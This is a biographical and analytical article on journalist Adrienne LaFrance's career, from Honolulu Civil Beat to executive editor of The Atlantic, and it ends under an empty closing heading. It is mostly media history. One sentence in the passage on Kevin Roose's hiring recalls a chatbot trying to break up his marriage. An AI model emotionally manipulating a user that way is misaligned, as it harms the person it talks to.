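# Adrienne LaFrance: From Honolulu Reporter to Executive Editor of The Atlantic

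## Reporting in Honolulu and Washington, and on the news business, before 2014

Adrienne LaFrance is an American journalist who has been executive editor of The Atlantic since 2019. The magazine, founded in Boston in 1857, covers politics, culture and ideas in print and daily on its website. Its editor in chief, Jeffrey Goldberg, makes the final decisions about what it publishes and is accountable for it to the owner. An executive editor ranks just below the editor in chief and usually runs much of the newsroom's daily work, from assigning and editing articles to hiring, though the division of duties varies by publication. Before joining The Atlantic in 2014, LaFrance worked for two public radio stations, an alternative weekly, a local news start-up, a publication about journalism and a newspaper chain, according to her Aspen Ideas Festival biography.

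### Civil Beat and its founder's money

LaFrance earned a bachelor's degree in journalism at Michigan State University and a master's at Boston University, and worked as a producer and news writer at WBUR, an NPR station in Boston. After moving to Hawaii, she anchored the weekend news at Hawaii Public Radio and was managing editor of Honolulu Weekly. Her published biographies do not give dates for these jobs. The first firm date is September 2010, when Honolulu Civil Beat hired her to cover the city. She was freelancing and teaching a journalism class at the University of Hawaii at the time. The announcement appeared alongside the first part of her three-day series on the leading candidates for mayor.

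Civil Beat, an online news organisation, was then four months old. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and Randy Ching, a former eBay executive, had set up its parent company, Peer News, in 2008, according to Nieman Lab, a Harvard-based publication about the future of news. They hired John Temple, the last editor of Denver's Rocky Mountain News, to lead a staff of twelve. Omidyar was the main funder but wanted the site to be a business, not a charity. Full membership cost $19.99 a month, and the site took no advertising. Six months after the launch, Omidyar was still covering the start-up costs, and neither he nor Temple would say how many subscribers it had, the journalism institute Poynter reported in *6 Months In, Honolulu Civil Beat Still Testing the Market For Paid*. Six years after the launch, the site became a nonprofit and dropped its paywall, Nieman Lab reported, which suggests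 that subscriptions never covered its costs.

LaFrance's job title there was "reporter-host" because, as Columbia Journalism Review explained, reporters were to discuss the news with readers as well as gather it. Only paying members could comment, and Temple credited that rule with keeping the discussion civil. Larry Geller, a Honolulu blogger and an early critic, told Poynter that many of the stories were solid but called the site "a gated community", whose work search engines could not find and other writers could not cite. Temple replied that readers had to pay for the Star-Advertiser, the city's daily newspaper, too. His reply addressed the price but did less to answer the complaint about reach, which matters a good deal to a newsroom covering public records and government spending, since a finding about city hall has little force if few residents can read it. Civil Beat did offer some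 stories free, and over the years it moved towards Geller's position.

### The Washington bureau

In July 2011 LaFrance opened Civil Beat's Washington bureau and began a blog called DC808, after Hawaii's area code. LaFrance covered Hawaii's congressional delegation, federal decisions that affected the islands, and the coming elections. Much of the coverage was of minor, local interest. When Honolulu council members and rail officials flew in for a transit conference that October, Civil Beat directed its readers to LaFrance's short posts on whom they met.

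In August 2011, during its first weeks, Honolulu Civil Beat's Washington bureau produced a more ambitious piece comparing how Hawaii's two members of the House of Representatives, Colleen Hanabusa and Mazie Hirono, had voted that year. It is not certain that LaFrance wrote it. Civil Beat took all 691 roll-call votes from January through August from the House clerk's public records, marked those on which the two Democrats differed, and asked both to explain themselves. They differed on 87 votes, or 13 per cent. In about a third of those cases one of them had not voted, so they openly disagreed on about 8 per cent of all votes, mostly over amendments to bills that both went on to support. None of the split votes was close enough for one member to have changed the result.

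Hirono and Hanabusa did differ on the military. Hirono voted against three large defence spending bills and Hanabusa voted for them. Hanabusa cited the many people in Hawaii whose living depends on the armed forces, while Hirono said her votes were a protest against the slow withdrawal from Afghanistan. They also split on American action in Libya and on patent reform, where Hanabusa had taken advice from a colleague with a Silicon Valley district and Hirono sided with small inventors. Hanabusa voted with a Republican majority against Hirono more than two dozen times, and Hirono voted with one against Hanabusa seven times. These differences were useful for voters to know because Hawaii had no Republican in Congress and Hirono was already running for the Senate. Both women supported federal recognition for Native Hawaiians, part of a larger argument over Hawaiian sovereignty that LaFrance returned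 to years later in an essay for The Atlantic.

### The ORI Anuenue Hale grants

The bureau's longest-running story was about a senior centre in Wahiawa, in central Oahu. It is a good example of accountability reporting, which checks how officials or companies use power and money.

The U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gives cities Community Development Block Grants for projects that mainly benefit people with low and moderate incomes. A city may pass the money to a nonprofit but must ensure that the nonprofit follows the federal conditions. If the city fails to do so, HUD can demand the money back from the city. Over about ten years, Honolulu passed $7.9 million of this money to the nonprofit ORI Anuenue Hale, which built a wellness centre for elderly and disabled people and a group of cabins named Camp Pineapple 808.

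HUD inspectors visited in April 2011 and found five people in the adult day-care programme of a centre meant for at least fifty clients a day. Staff would not produce documents. The department gave the city thirty days to fix the problems or the whole sum would have to be repaid, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *HUD seeks $7.9M back from city and Central Oahu nonprofit*. The city's managing director, Douglas Chin, hoped the trouble was "a bookkeeping matter". ORI officials told the newspaper that HUD was judging from a single visit, that staff had withheld health records to protect clients' privacy, and that HUD had never told them how many clients would be enough.

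The city and the nonprofit promised in June to comply. In August the city sent HUD a report on time, but a HUD spokeswoman told DC808 that it was incomplete in two important areas, according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *HUD Calls Honolulu Report Lacking* (2011). On September 29 LaFrance reported that the city's latest letter still left key questions unanswered, and that the city had until the end of October to satisfy HUD or risk having to return the money, which Honolulu Civil Beat rounded up to $8 million.

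Three weeks later the Washington bureau obtained the correspondence, and Honolulu Civil Beat's *Issues at Senior Center Unresolved as Federal Deadline Looms* (2011) described what was missing. The city had missed HUD's September 30 deadline for reviewing ORI's financial ties to other organisations. Its budget director, Michael Hansen, explained that ORI's chief financial contact had been on leave. HUD had also asked how many people used the centre. After months without giving specific figures, the city admitted that the number did not regularly reach fifty, promised a plan to raise it, and reported that five new elderly people had joined classes since August. HUD also asked what ORI charged for the cabins, because high fees would shut out the poorer clients the grants were meant to serve. ORI was still drawing up a list of fees, though its brochure advertised the camp for weddings, banquets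 and corporate events.

The deadline was October 31, and on the evening of November 1 HUD told the blog DC808 that it had received "nothing yet", according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *Did Honolulu Miss Federal Deadline?* (2011). Honolulu Civil Beat's *Honolulu on the Hook for $7.9M?* (2012) reported that the city did submit a plan but then waited more than two months for an answer, a delay HUD blamed on the holidays and an office move. HUD replied in January that ORI was working on the problems but was still in breach. Honolulu Civil Beat's *HUD Says ORI Still in Violation* (2012) gave the new deadlines, which were the end of January for the fee information, overdue since October, and the end of June for full compliance. Honolulu Civil Beat's *ORI Done With Federal CDBG Funds* (2012) credits LaFrance by name with the February report that ORI would take no more block grants and was turning down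 almost $200,000 already set aside for it.

HUD found the problem through routine monitoring. LaFrance and the bureau contributed persistent follow-up, asking at each deadline whether the city had delivered and reading its letters explaining why it had not.

The outcome came in June 2013, long after LaFrance had left the beat, when HUD sent the mayor a fifteen-page report with much graver findings. Nick Grube described them in Honolulu Civil Beat's *HUD Nails City for $8 Million in ORI Mismanagement Fiasco* (2013). The city had paid eight times the market value for land used as a parking lot. It had failed for seven years to act on a 2004 letter in which ORI recorded negotiating a $90,000 payment from a contractor in exchange for a $5.3 million contract. In 2010 it had also forgiven nearly $1.2 million in older loans to ORI, a decision HUD traced to city employees who were running for office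 with donations from ORI's representatives. HUD demanded the full $7.9 million.

In negotiations, the city offered $1.88 million and HUD lowered its demand to about $3 million, according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *HUD Tells Honolulu to Pay $3 Million for ORI Grant Mismanagement* (2014). HUD also said that ORI had broken no rule by donating to campaigns, but it faulted the city for ignoring conflicts of interest. Honolulu ultimately repaid nothing. Instead, an August 2014 order required it to spend $2.9 million on projects HUD approved, including a fire station, a new city housing office and the renovation of a building for homeless people, according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *City, HUD Agree on $2.9 Million Spending Plan to Resolve Dispute* (2014). ORI had to serve fifty disabled clients a day for five years instead of the original twenty, and HUD lifted its conditions on the cabins. The questions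 about kickbacks and political influence were never fully resolved, and the city's Ethics Commission still had an investigation open at the time. It is hard to say whether the press coverage affected the outcome, since HUD had its own inspectors and its own reasons to settle.

### Writing about newspapers, and working for a chain of them

In March 2012 Temple announced that LaFrance was leaving to become a staff writer at Nieman Lab, but would keep covering Hawaii's delegation for Civil Beat as a contributor. At Nieman Lab she covered the news business, particularly the question of who would pay for local reporting once print advertising no longer did. Civil Beat had been trying to answer the same question with Omidyar's money.

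For *Lessons from the Motor City*, LaFrance (2012) went to Detroit for evidence of what New Orleans could expect, since the Times-Picayune had just announced that it would stop printing every day. Detroit's two newspapers had cut home delivery to three days a week in 2009, and she found them still struggling three years later. She began with an example of the reporting a city stands to lose. In 2008 reporters at the Detroit Free Press uncovered text messages that led to the mayor's resignation and jailing, and the paper won a Pulitzer Prize for the work. Detroit is only one case, and its economy was in worse shape than most, but it was the closest thing to a precedent available.

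In *Changing trains*, LaFrance (2013) reported on a New York University blog, devoted to a single Manhattan neighbourhood, as it moved from The New York Times to New York magazine. In a May 2012 article listed by Nieman Lab (2012), she wrote about the author Rory O'Connor's argument that a famous name would not be enough to carry a news organisation through the upheaval in media. In all this work she wrote about technology as the thing that had upset newspapers' finances, but not yet about the power of the companies behind it.

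The one early piece in which LaFrance looks directly at a technology founder, *What does Pierre Omidyar see in journalism?* (2013), is friendly. In October 2013 Omidyar announced a national news organisation with Glenn Greenwald, Laura Poitras and Jeremy Scahill, journalists known for their reporting on American surveillance and the military. He was reportedly ready to put in at least $250 million. LaFrance described him sitting in the open newsroom, a few feet from her old desk, and writing code for the site. By her account, he had a seat on the editorial board and helped plan special projects, but he seldom commented on daily stories, and when he did it was to add questions, not to steer the coverage. She concluded that he saw journalism as a means to a better-functioning democracy.

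This account is first-hand, and Temple supported part of it when he told Poynter (2013) that Omidyar was in the newsroom almost every day. But LaFrance was a former employee who, as the essay discloses, still reported for Civil Beat fairly regularly. She did not ask what a newsroom risks when it depends on one technology fortune, or how it would cover that fortune if it had to. The ORI stories are also about power, but that of a city government and a federal department. It would be a mistake to read either the essay or the ORI stories as an early form of opinions she published a decade later.

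LaFrance's last employer before The Atlantic was Digital First Media, which had 75 daily newspapers. Nieman Lab's biography of her lists this job before her time at Nieman Lab, but Temple's announcement shows that she went to Nieman Lab straight from Civil Beat, so she must have joined Digital First Media afterwards. She was a national reporter for its Project Thunderdome in New York, specialising in investigations and national news. Thunderdome was a central newsroom of about fifty people that produced national news and sections on topics such as health and technology for all the company's papers, so that local staff could focus on local stories. Some local staff resented it as an imposition on their judgement.

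Digital First Media announced Thunderdome's closure on April 2, 2014, three years after announcing the project and with fewer than half the planned sections running. Nieman Lab's *The newsonomics of Digital First Media's Thunderdome implosion (and coming sale)* (2014) attributes the closure to falling print advertising and to a sale being prepared by the majority owner, the investment firm Alden Global Capital. Shutting Thunderdome would save about $5 million a year. Most of the staff worked their last day on April 17, according to Poynter (2015). LaFrance had worked there only for a time, and by the end of the year she was a senior associate editor at The Atlantic.

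## Writing and editing technology coverage at The Atlantic, 2014 to 2017

LaFrance joined The Atlantic in 2014 as an editor, though short biographies often say she joined as a technology writer. In September 2014, her Atlantic staff page, *Adrienne LaFrance*, listed her as a senior associate editor who oversaw the Technology Channel, the technology section of the magazine's website. The Atlantic still gave her that title in December. She then became a senior editor and later a staff writer, according to Ahmed (2021) in *The Atlantic announces four editorial promotions*. She was a staff writer by 2016, and in 2017 the magazine made her editor of TheAtlantic.com.

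LaFrance's bylined articles show only part of her work in these years. An editor in charge of a section also chooses, assigns and reworks other people's stories, and her name doesn't appear on them.

### Counting the men and women in her own reporting

In 2013, the year before she joined the magazine, LaFrance began measuring how much her own work added to the gender imbalance in the news. The Global Media Monitoring Project, an international survey, had found in 2010 that women made up 24 per cent of the people in the news. Nathan Matias, a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab who studied gender in the media, helped her measure her work.

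LaFrance and Matias took 136 of her stories from the twelve months to August 13, 2013, published in newspapers and on websites including The Washington Post, Nieman Lab and Civil Beat. They chose longer pieces that had usually needed several interviews and left out essays, blog-style items and summaries of other people's reporting. Matias extracted the names and ran them through a program that sorted them by gender. It found 1,566 men and 509 women, so about 25 per cent were women. Fifty-two of the stories quoted no women. LaFrance published the results on Medium as *I Analyzed a Year of My Reporting for Gender Bias*.

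Media Report to Women's *An Honest Look at Source Gender Balance in One's Own Reporting* (2013) praised the exercise that September but described the total, 2,075, as a number of persons when it was a number of mentions. As LaFrance explained, a woman who came up repeatedly was counted each time. Not everyone on the list was a source. The program could not classify another 411 names, among them Beethoven, Beyoncé and Voldemort, and she left those out of the percentages. Women's share would have been about 20 per cent if all 411 had been men, and 37 per cent if all had been women. Both extremes are unlikely, and men would be well ahead in either case.

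When LaFrance told journalist friends about the figures, many defended her by saying that she covered politics, media and technology, which were all run by men. She accepted that deadlines and access limit a reporter's choice of sources, and she doubted that quotas would help. But she thought part of the reason reporters could not find good women sources was that they weren't trying hard enough. She wrote that in more than ten years, only one editor had sent her back to find more women.

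Matias repeated the analysis on LaFrance's 2015 work, and The Atlantic published *I Analyzed a Year of My Reporting for Gender Bias (Again)* in early 2016. Women's share had fallen to 22 per cent according to Reynolds's *This journalist tackled gender inequality in the best (and most scientific) way*, or 23 per cent according to Portside's *The #ManPanel Problem*. LaFrance called the result "distressing" and described herself as "one of the forces actively contributing to" the exclusion of women.

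The drop of two or three points is too small to mean much, given how many names the program had failed to classify the first time. Her subjects had also changed, since she now worked for a technology section. *This Week We're Exploring Gender Inequality in Tech* reports that Motherboard, a technology site, checked 115 of its own stories from one week in 2016 by hand. Women were 19.3 per cent of the people mentioned, and 22.5 per cent in stories by women. Motherboard counted each person once per story, so the two methods do not match exactly, but its results suggest that LaFrance's figure was ordinary for the field.

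Reporters may not be able to do much about how few women they quote. The essay that Portside republished attributes the imbalance to who holds senior jobs. Journalists call senior people at well-known institutions, and those people are mostly men. At ten leading foreign policy think tanks in Washington, women held 21 per cent of the policy jobs in 2014. On this view, LaFrance's second count helps to excuse reporters, because she had tried to quote more women and had not managed it.

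Her colleague Ed Yong, a science writer, got a different result. Prompted by her article, he checked his own stories from 2016 and found that 24 per cent of the people he quoted were women. He then kept looking for sources on each story until his list included several women, and logged the results in a spreadsheet. The share rose to between 42 and 61 per cent, depending on the month, Reynolds reported, and the extra work took about fifteen minutes, according to News Co/Lab's *Building news savvy* (2018). LaFrance also had figures to go by, since Matias sent her updates over three years, as he notes in *Adrienne LaFrance Journalistic Gender Diversity* (2016). So the longer search probably helped Yong more than the counting did. News Co/Lab credits both writers with repairing their sourcing, but only Yong's numbers support that.

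Yong's success does not fully answer the objection, because a science reporter can choose among many qualified experts on a new finding, while a reporter covering Facebook cannot choose who runs it. The proportion of women in a field also matters. An anthropologist who wrote for Forbes and cited both LaFrance and Yong found that women were 45 per cent of the researchers she had named in 222 articles, although she had not tried for balance. She explained in Powered by Osteons' *Gender Ratio in Bioarchaeology Media Coverage* (2019) that her main subject was bioarchaeology, where women are the majority.

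### Driverless cars and a lost newspaper series

In September 2015, LaFrance's article *Self-Driving Cars Could Save 300,000 Lives Per Decade in America* estimated how many lives driverless cars could realistically save. Researchers had estimated that the cars could cut traffic deaths by up to 90 per cent by the middle of the century. A 90 per cent cut from the number of American deaths in 2013 would save 29,447 lives a year, or nearly 300,000 in a decade and about 1.5 million in fifty years. In a passage that the Lifeboat Foundation reproduced, the article compares this with modern vaccines, which save 42,000 lives for each year's births in the United States.

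The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are generous. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the 90 per cent figure came from a paper by the consulting firm McKinsey based on interviews with thirty experts, so it was informed opinion about cars that hardly existed yet. It was also an upper limit, which McKinsey expected the cars to reach only by mid-century. The total of 1.5 million lives saved in fifty years assumes the full saving from the first year.

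In *Selling AI*, Bailey and Erickson (2019) call claims about lives saved a misleading attempt to steer the discussion of road safety away from other approaches. LaFrance's own opening gives their point some support. About 60,000 people died on American roads in 1970, and she credits seat belts and airbags with much of the improvement since then. She offers this as proof that change on such a scale is possible, but it happened without driverless cars.

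The belief that the cars would be safer has held up well so far. Cars run by Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, are about 80 per cent less likely than human drivers to have a serious crash, according to The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one*. But The Argument put Waymo's San Francisco fleet at around a thousand cars, and fleets of that size are too small to prevent anywhere near the forecast 29,000 deaths a year.

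LaFrance's *Raiders of the Lost Web*, published on October 14, 2015, is about "The Crossing", a 34-part investigative series that the Rocky Mountain News, John Temple's newspaper before Civil Beat, had published online. The series was a Pulitzer Prize finalist in 2008 and then disappeared from the web. LaFrance asks how such highly regarded work could vanish and what it would take to keep anything online.

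Part of her answer was technical. Jason Scott of the Internet Archive told her that a damaged sheet of paper may still be partly readable, but a lost file usually leaves nothing. The rest was about what people choose to value. *Raiders of the Lost Web* (LaFrance, 2015) quotes the historian Abby Rumsey, who said that most American films made between 1912 and 1929 are gone because nobody thought them worth keeping, even though people knew how to preserve them. LaFrance concluded that nothing online survives unless somebody decides to save it.

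She also wrote that the web "was intended to be a messaging system, not a library", in an extract quoted in beSpacific's *Commentary*. This history is doubtful, because Tim Berners-Lee's 1989 proposal for what became the web was a plan to stop the physics laboratory CERN from losing track of its own information. But her practical conclusion does not depend on the web's original purpose. "The Crossing" did eventually come back online. The Atlantic's *The Irony of Writing About Digital Preservation* (2015), a reply by a writer familiar with the field, said her article had touched on most of the problems that digital archivists face.

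Both pieces are mainly explanatory. The one on cars does not discuss who would own the fleets, at least in its central argument, and the one on the web is more about neglect than anyone's power.

### Facebook in India

In February 2016 LaFrance wrote directly about the power of Facebook, whose Free Basics service gave people in more than thirty countries free but limited internet access. In India, Facebook planned to offer the service through the phone company Reliance Communications. Opponents said this broke net neutrality, the principle that carriers should treat all internet traffic alike. On February 8 India's telecommunications regulator banned carriers from charging different prices for different internet services, which ended the plan.

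The next day, LaFrance (2016) wrote in *Not Another Net-Neutrality Story* about the setback for Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, who had earlier asked in the Times of India, "Who could possibly be against this?" Marc Andreessen, a Facebook board member, responded to the ban by tweeting that anti-colonialism had been economically catastrophic for Indians for decades and asking why they should stop now. *Spotlight on India's Internet* recounts that he quickly deleted the tweet and apologised (Chaudhury, 2016).

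LaFrance's second article that week, "Facebook and the New Colonialism", included an argument by Deepika Bahri, a scholar of postcolonial literature at Emory University. Boing Boing's *Facebook's "Free Basics" and colonialism* (2016) reprinted the argument. In the six-step pattern Bahri described, the newcomer arrives as a saviour, talks of equality and basic rights, and hides a long-term interest in profit behind that talk. It defends partial access as better than none, works with local elites, and accuses its critics of ingratitude.

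The pattern quite closely fits what Facebook's leaders said in public. Facebook's case rested on the claim that poor Indians were better off with a few free websites than with none, and the pattern does not settle whether that is true. Woudhuysen (2016), in *No, Facebook isn't the British Raj*, rejected the comparison with empire and called the row "a storm in a chai cup". The outcome gives Woudhuysen some support, because India refused Facebook by a regulator's order, and a colony could not have refused its rulers that way. But a weaker version of Bahri's argument still holds, because a company that pays for people's internet access also gets to decide what they can reach, even if it means well.

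### What counts as a robot

LaFrance's longest article on automation in these years was "What Is a Robot?", published in March 2016 and reprinted by Nextgov, a site about government technology, as *What Exactly is a Robot?* (2016). The experts in it disagreed on the definition. Kate Darling of the MIT Media Lab told LaFrance that a robot must have a body and that a program without one is only a bot. Alonzo Kelly, a robotics professor at Carnegie Mellon, was willing to call a dishwasher a robot. Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, thought legs and eyes mattered less than whether a machine could look after itself without much guidance.

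LaFrance used history to show how easily people misjudge a machine's independence. In 1928 crowds in London came to see Eric, a metal figure that stood up and spoke. Its inventor said the machine talked by itself, but a hidden person or a radio link probably supplied the voice. Ajeeb, a chess-playing automaton popular in New York in the 1880s, had a man inside.

People also respond to machines as if they were alive. Darling asked volunteers to smash small cockroach-shaped robots with a mallet, and those who had first read that the robot was called Frank and that it liked the colour red were more likely to hesitate. Companies can make use of this response. LaFrance suggested that Google had reason to make its driverless car look cute, and to keep the public from associating it with the humanoid machines of Boston Dynamics, a robotics company Google then owned. Neil Richards, a law professor,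 and William Smart, a computer scientist, warned that lawmakers might regulate a robot according to how human it looked rather than what it did.

The blog Afflictor (2016) admired the essay but called the insistence that a robot have a body dangerous, arguing that a robot is anything that takes instructions and completes a task. That objection is stronger now, because the AI systems that have spread most widely since then are programs without bodies, and some of what LaFrance imagined for 2096, such as assistants that finish people's sentences, was ordinary within ten years.

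Her account of jobs needs a similar correction. She wrote that Oxford scholars had predicted the computerisation of almost half of all jobs, perhaps as soon as the 2030s. The scholars, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, had only estimated how many American jobs were at risk because machines might become able to do them. Computerisation on that scale has not happened. Tibke (2016), in *What Is a Robot?*, objected instead that LaFrance left out the jobs robotics might create.

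In the end LaFrance decided that the definition mattered less than "who is in control". She mostly meant control by people or by machines, including how much people hand over and whether they notice. The technology reporter John Markoff raised the other meaning in his interview with her. He described young adults surrounded by "a soup of algorithms" that told them where to eat and whom to date, and asked whether those algorithms were working in their interest. LaFrance concluded that society needed to discuss how much control humans were willing to give up. She did not ask which companies would gain it, although she had written about Facebook in India the month before.

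## Running the website and then the newsroom, 2017 to 2026

In mid-2017, Jeffrey Goldberg made LaFrance editor of TheAtlantic.com. She had already edited its Science, Technology and Health sections, according to MediaPost's *LaFrance Upped To 'Atlantic' Executive Editor*. She succeeded J.J. Gould and was to manage daily editorial operations and oversee reporters on ten news desks, according to FIPP's *The Atlantic promotes Matt Thompson to executive editor*. She reported directly to Goldberg, as did the editor of the print magazine and the heads of video and design.

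The site was growing quickly when she took over. Its audience in the first half of 2017 was 36 per cent larger than a year earlier, and in May it reached a record 42.3 million visitors. The magazine published these figures when it announced her promotion, but the growth happened under Gould.

By late 2018 LaFrance had two deputies. Swati Sharma had come from The Washington Post early that year, and Goldberg and LaFrance then promoted Gillian White, who had started on the business desk. The magazine was adding 100 staff across the company at the time, according to The Atlantic's *Gillian B. White Promoted to Deputy Editor at TheAtlantic.com*.

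### Executive editor, in two stages

LaFrance became executive editor in March 2019. She continued to run the website and also took charge of the video and podcast teams and all projects that ran across more than one platform. Sharma took over the site's daily coverage, and Sarah Yager took over editorial operations, including budgets and personnel. MediaPost reported that the print teams remained under Don Peck and his deputy, Denise Wills, rather than LaFrance.

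That limit lasted about two years. On March 22, 2021, Ahmed reported that LaFrance had expanded her role and "now oversees all of editorial", though the wider duties may have begun a little earlier. In the same round of promotions, John Swansburg took charge of producing the print magazine each month. Yager became deputy executive editor, in charge of art, photography, copy editing and fact-checking, and Bhumika Tharoor took on strategy and subscriber growth. Short biographies that say only that LaFrance has been executive editor since 2019 omit her wider duties, which were arguably a larger change than the promotion itself. In a later reorganisation, the new head of audio, Claudine Ebeid, and a new managing editor, Andrea Valdez, both reported to LaFrance, according to Podnews' *Claudine Ebeid Joins The Atlantic as Executive Producer of Audio*.

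On the podcast Coffee with a Journalist in April 2022, LaFrance described her role, gave her views on cold pitches (story proposals from strangers), and advised sources on how to approach a journalist.

Nieman Lab's *Promoting based on potential* (2019) called LaFrance the first woman to be executive editor in the magazine's 162 years. That is probably correct, but the position seems to be much newer than the magazine. When Goldberg promoted LaFrance in 2017, he also promoted Matt Thompson, who moved "into a new role as executive editor", according to InPublishing's *Editorial promotions at The Atlantic*. The phrase could mean only that the job was new to Thompson, but an archived masthead from the months between Goldberg's appointment in October 2016 and Gould's departure lists no executive editor among the senior editors. Thompson appears to have been the first executive editor in the modern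 newsroom and LaFrance the second, though someone may have held the title earlier in the magazine's history.

The job also changed when LaFrance took it. Thompson had handled long-term projects, audio, staff development and the editorial side of subscriptions, while LaFrance ran the website. In 2019 she kept the website and took on much of Thompson's work. Her earlier promotion to run the website may be the more telling first, because the site had existed since the 1990s and LaFrance told Nieman Lab that no woman had been in charge of it before her.

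### Women in the magazine's leadership

Women's share of the magazine's editorial leadership rose from 17 per cent in 2016 to 63 per cent by June 2019, Nieman Lab reported. Women made up 75 per cent of the newsroom's hires in 2018. LaFrance recalled that when she became technology editor in 2014, no woman at the magazine was senior to her.

Nieman Lab did not explain who counted as a leader, which matters when the group is so small. The masthead from around the end of 2016 lists eight editors above the senior editors and correspondents. The top five were men, but the literary editor and both managing editors were women, so women would make up 38 per cent. Leaving out some of those posts could easily give 17 per cent. There is little doubt that the share rose, since women held most of the top newsroom jobs after the promotions of March 2019.

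To explain the change, Goldberg said he had learned from his wife, an adviser on gender issues, that employers judge men on their potential and women on their experience. He began looking for people inside the magazine who did not resemble its earlier editors, and called LaFrance "a perfect case in point". He said he had since made a dozen or more appointments the same way.

LaFrance talked more about procedure. She wanted every list of finalists to be strong and varied, and she accepted that this meant searching again and hiring more slowly. She had reached a similar view of reporting when she counted the men and women in her own stories. She also told Nieman Lab that women would reach the top only if the magazine gave them jobs no woman there had held.

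LaFrance does not deserve most of the credit for the figures, because Goldberg made the top appointments and she was at first one of the people he promoted. She shared in later decisions, such as White's promotion. The expansion also helped, because a newsroom that is adding jobs can change its leadership without waiting for people to leave. Goldberg told Nieman Lab that the new posts gave him "room to maneuver".

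The change had not yet reached the magazine's cover stories. Men had written them in 11 of the 15 print issues since January 2018. Goldberg said that the few American journalists able to write a 10,000-word cover story were almost all white men. He was judging writers by experience, a habit he had blamed for holding women back, and he admitted that he had not done enough to train other writers for the work. LaFrance was not yet responsible for the print magazine.

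LaFrance said its most loyal readers were also disproportionately male, although the audience as a whole was more evenly split. She expected better journalism on every subject to bring in more women. She may be right, but that does not explain why the existing journalism had attracted so many more loyal male readers. The leadership figures stop in 2019, two years before LaFrance took charge of all of editorial, so they don't show how she has run the full newsroom.

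### Hiring reporters to cover technology

LaFrance's part in hiring is easier to document than most of her work because she and Goldberg both sign the notes announcing new colleagues. In August 2019 they hired Kaitlyn Tiffany, a writer on internet culture, for the technology desk and praised her "weird internet knowledge" (Talking Biz News, 2019).

In autumn 2026 The Atlantic hired better-known technology reporters. On September 29 Goldberg and LaFrance announced that Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, was joining as a contributing writer. In their memo, printed in *Tech columnist Roose joining The Atlantic* (Roush, 2026), they called him one of the most creative and ambitious journalists covering technology, and said that he and others would help guide the magazine through "this revolutionary moment in tech". They also recalled that a chatbot had once tried to break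 up his marriage. That day The Atlantic published an excerpt from his book *The AGI Chronicles* about the rivalry between the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Roose and the journalist Casey Newton are also starting a podcast, *Machine Gods*, which NPR will launch in 2027.

On October 9, Goldberg and LaFrance announced the hiring of Mike Isaac, who had been the leading technology reporter at The New York Times for twelve years. Isaac was to start in December as a staff writer and stay in the San Francisco Bay Area. They singled out his reporting on Uber and on Meta, the owner of Facebook, and wrote that he was joining "as we work overtime to expand our presence in Silicon Valley" (Editor & Publisher, *The Atlantic announces Mike Isaac as staff writer*, 2026).

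This is the clearest statement of what the magazine's editors want from their technology coverage, and LaFrance signed it. By then she had published several essays attacking the power of technology companies. But both editors signed the notes, and neither note identifies who first suggested Roose or Isaac, so they don't establish that the hires were her project. The editors praised the two men's reporting. An office full of reporters near the companies can produce more scoops, but it can also make a magazine more dependent on executives who return its calls. Isaac is known for investigating Uber and Meta, which makes that dependence less likely.

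The expansion went beyond technology. Alongside Roose, the magazine announced two staff writers, three senior editors and a producer for video podcasts. In November it added three more staff writers and an editor for a book club that will open in 2027, according to Editor & Publisher's *The Atlantic announces Amanda Mull, Annalisa Quinn and Erik Slavin as staff* (2026). One of the writers, Amanda Mull, was returning to The Atlantic, which had first hired her in 2018, when LaFrance ran the website.

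### An owner from Silicon Valley

The magazine has ties to the industry these reporters will cover. In July 2017 Laurene Powell Jobs, the widow of Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs, agreed to buy a majority of The Atlantic through her organisation, Emerson Collective. Nieman Lab wrote that the purchase "fueled a hiring spree", which means it paid for some of the growth LaFrance helped to manage.

The magazine has needed that support at times. It lost about $20 million in a single year early in this decade. It is now profitable and has 1.6 million subscribers, according to *The Atlantic’s CEO on AI, Billionaire Owners, and Moonlighting as a Creator*, a September 2026 episode of the podcast Channels with Peter Kafka. Subscription revenue makes the newsroom less dependent on its owner for wages, but as majority owner she can still replace the people in charge.

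LaFrance had worked under a similar arrangement at Civil Beat, which Pierre Omidyar funded with money from eBay. She had no documented part in the sale of The Atlantic. When she and Goldberg spoke to Nieman Lab in 2019, he brought up the expansion that followed the sale, and she did not discuss the owner in her published answers. The purchase and the hiring that followed are not evidence that Powell Jobs has influenced an article.

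### The agreement with OpenAI

In 2024 The Atlantic agreed to let OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, train its AI models on the magazine's archives. Nicholas Thompson, the magazine's chief executive and a former editor in chief of Wired, defended the decision in *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* (2024), an interview for The Verge's *Decoder*. "AI is coming. It is coming quickly," Thompson said, and he wanted the magazine to be part of the transition. The case for the deal is that an AI company may change how people find articles whether or not publishers cooperate, so a publisher does better to negotiate while it has something to sell. But the publisher may also be helping to build a product that answers readers' questions without sending them to the magazine.

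Two years later, Thompson was still discussing what the agreement had and had not delivered, on Channels with Peter Kafka. He also thought publishers might need to earn money from a web that bots and AI agents increasingly use in place of people.

Thompson negotiates for the business, while LaFrance works for the newsroom. In Long Lead's *Running on AI*, he described "a very firm rule of church and state" between the business and the newsroom. He said he had no idea what the magazine would publish on a given day and could not stop it from running a story trashing its biggest advertisers. This rule protects editors from the chief executive but gives them no say in what he sells, including their newsroom's archive, which he licensed to OpenAI. Thompson, not LaFrance, explained the agreement in public, and any claim that she approved of it or opposed it would be a guess.

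The magazine has continued to criticise AI companies. On August 12, 2026, it published "It May Be Time to Panic About AI" by Matteo Wong, a staff writer. Wong then appeared on WNYC's *When AI Models Go Rogue* to discuss potentially dangerous mistakes by some of the biggest companies. The article shows that the agreement has not silenced the newsroom, though it may have softened other articles. LaFrance oversees all of editorial, so the article came out under her management. That does not mean she assigned or edited it, and the credit for the reporting belongs to Wong.

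### The chief executive's podcast

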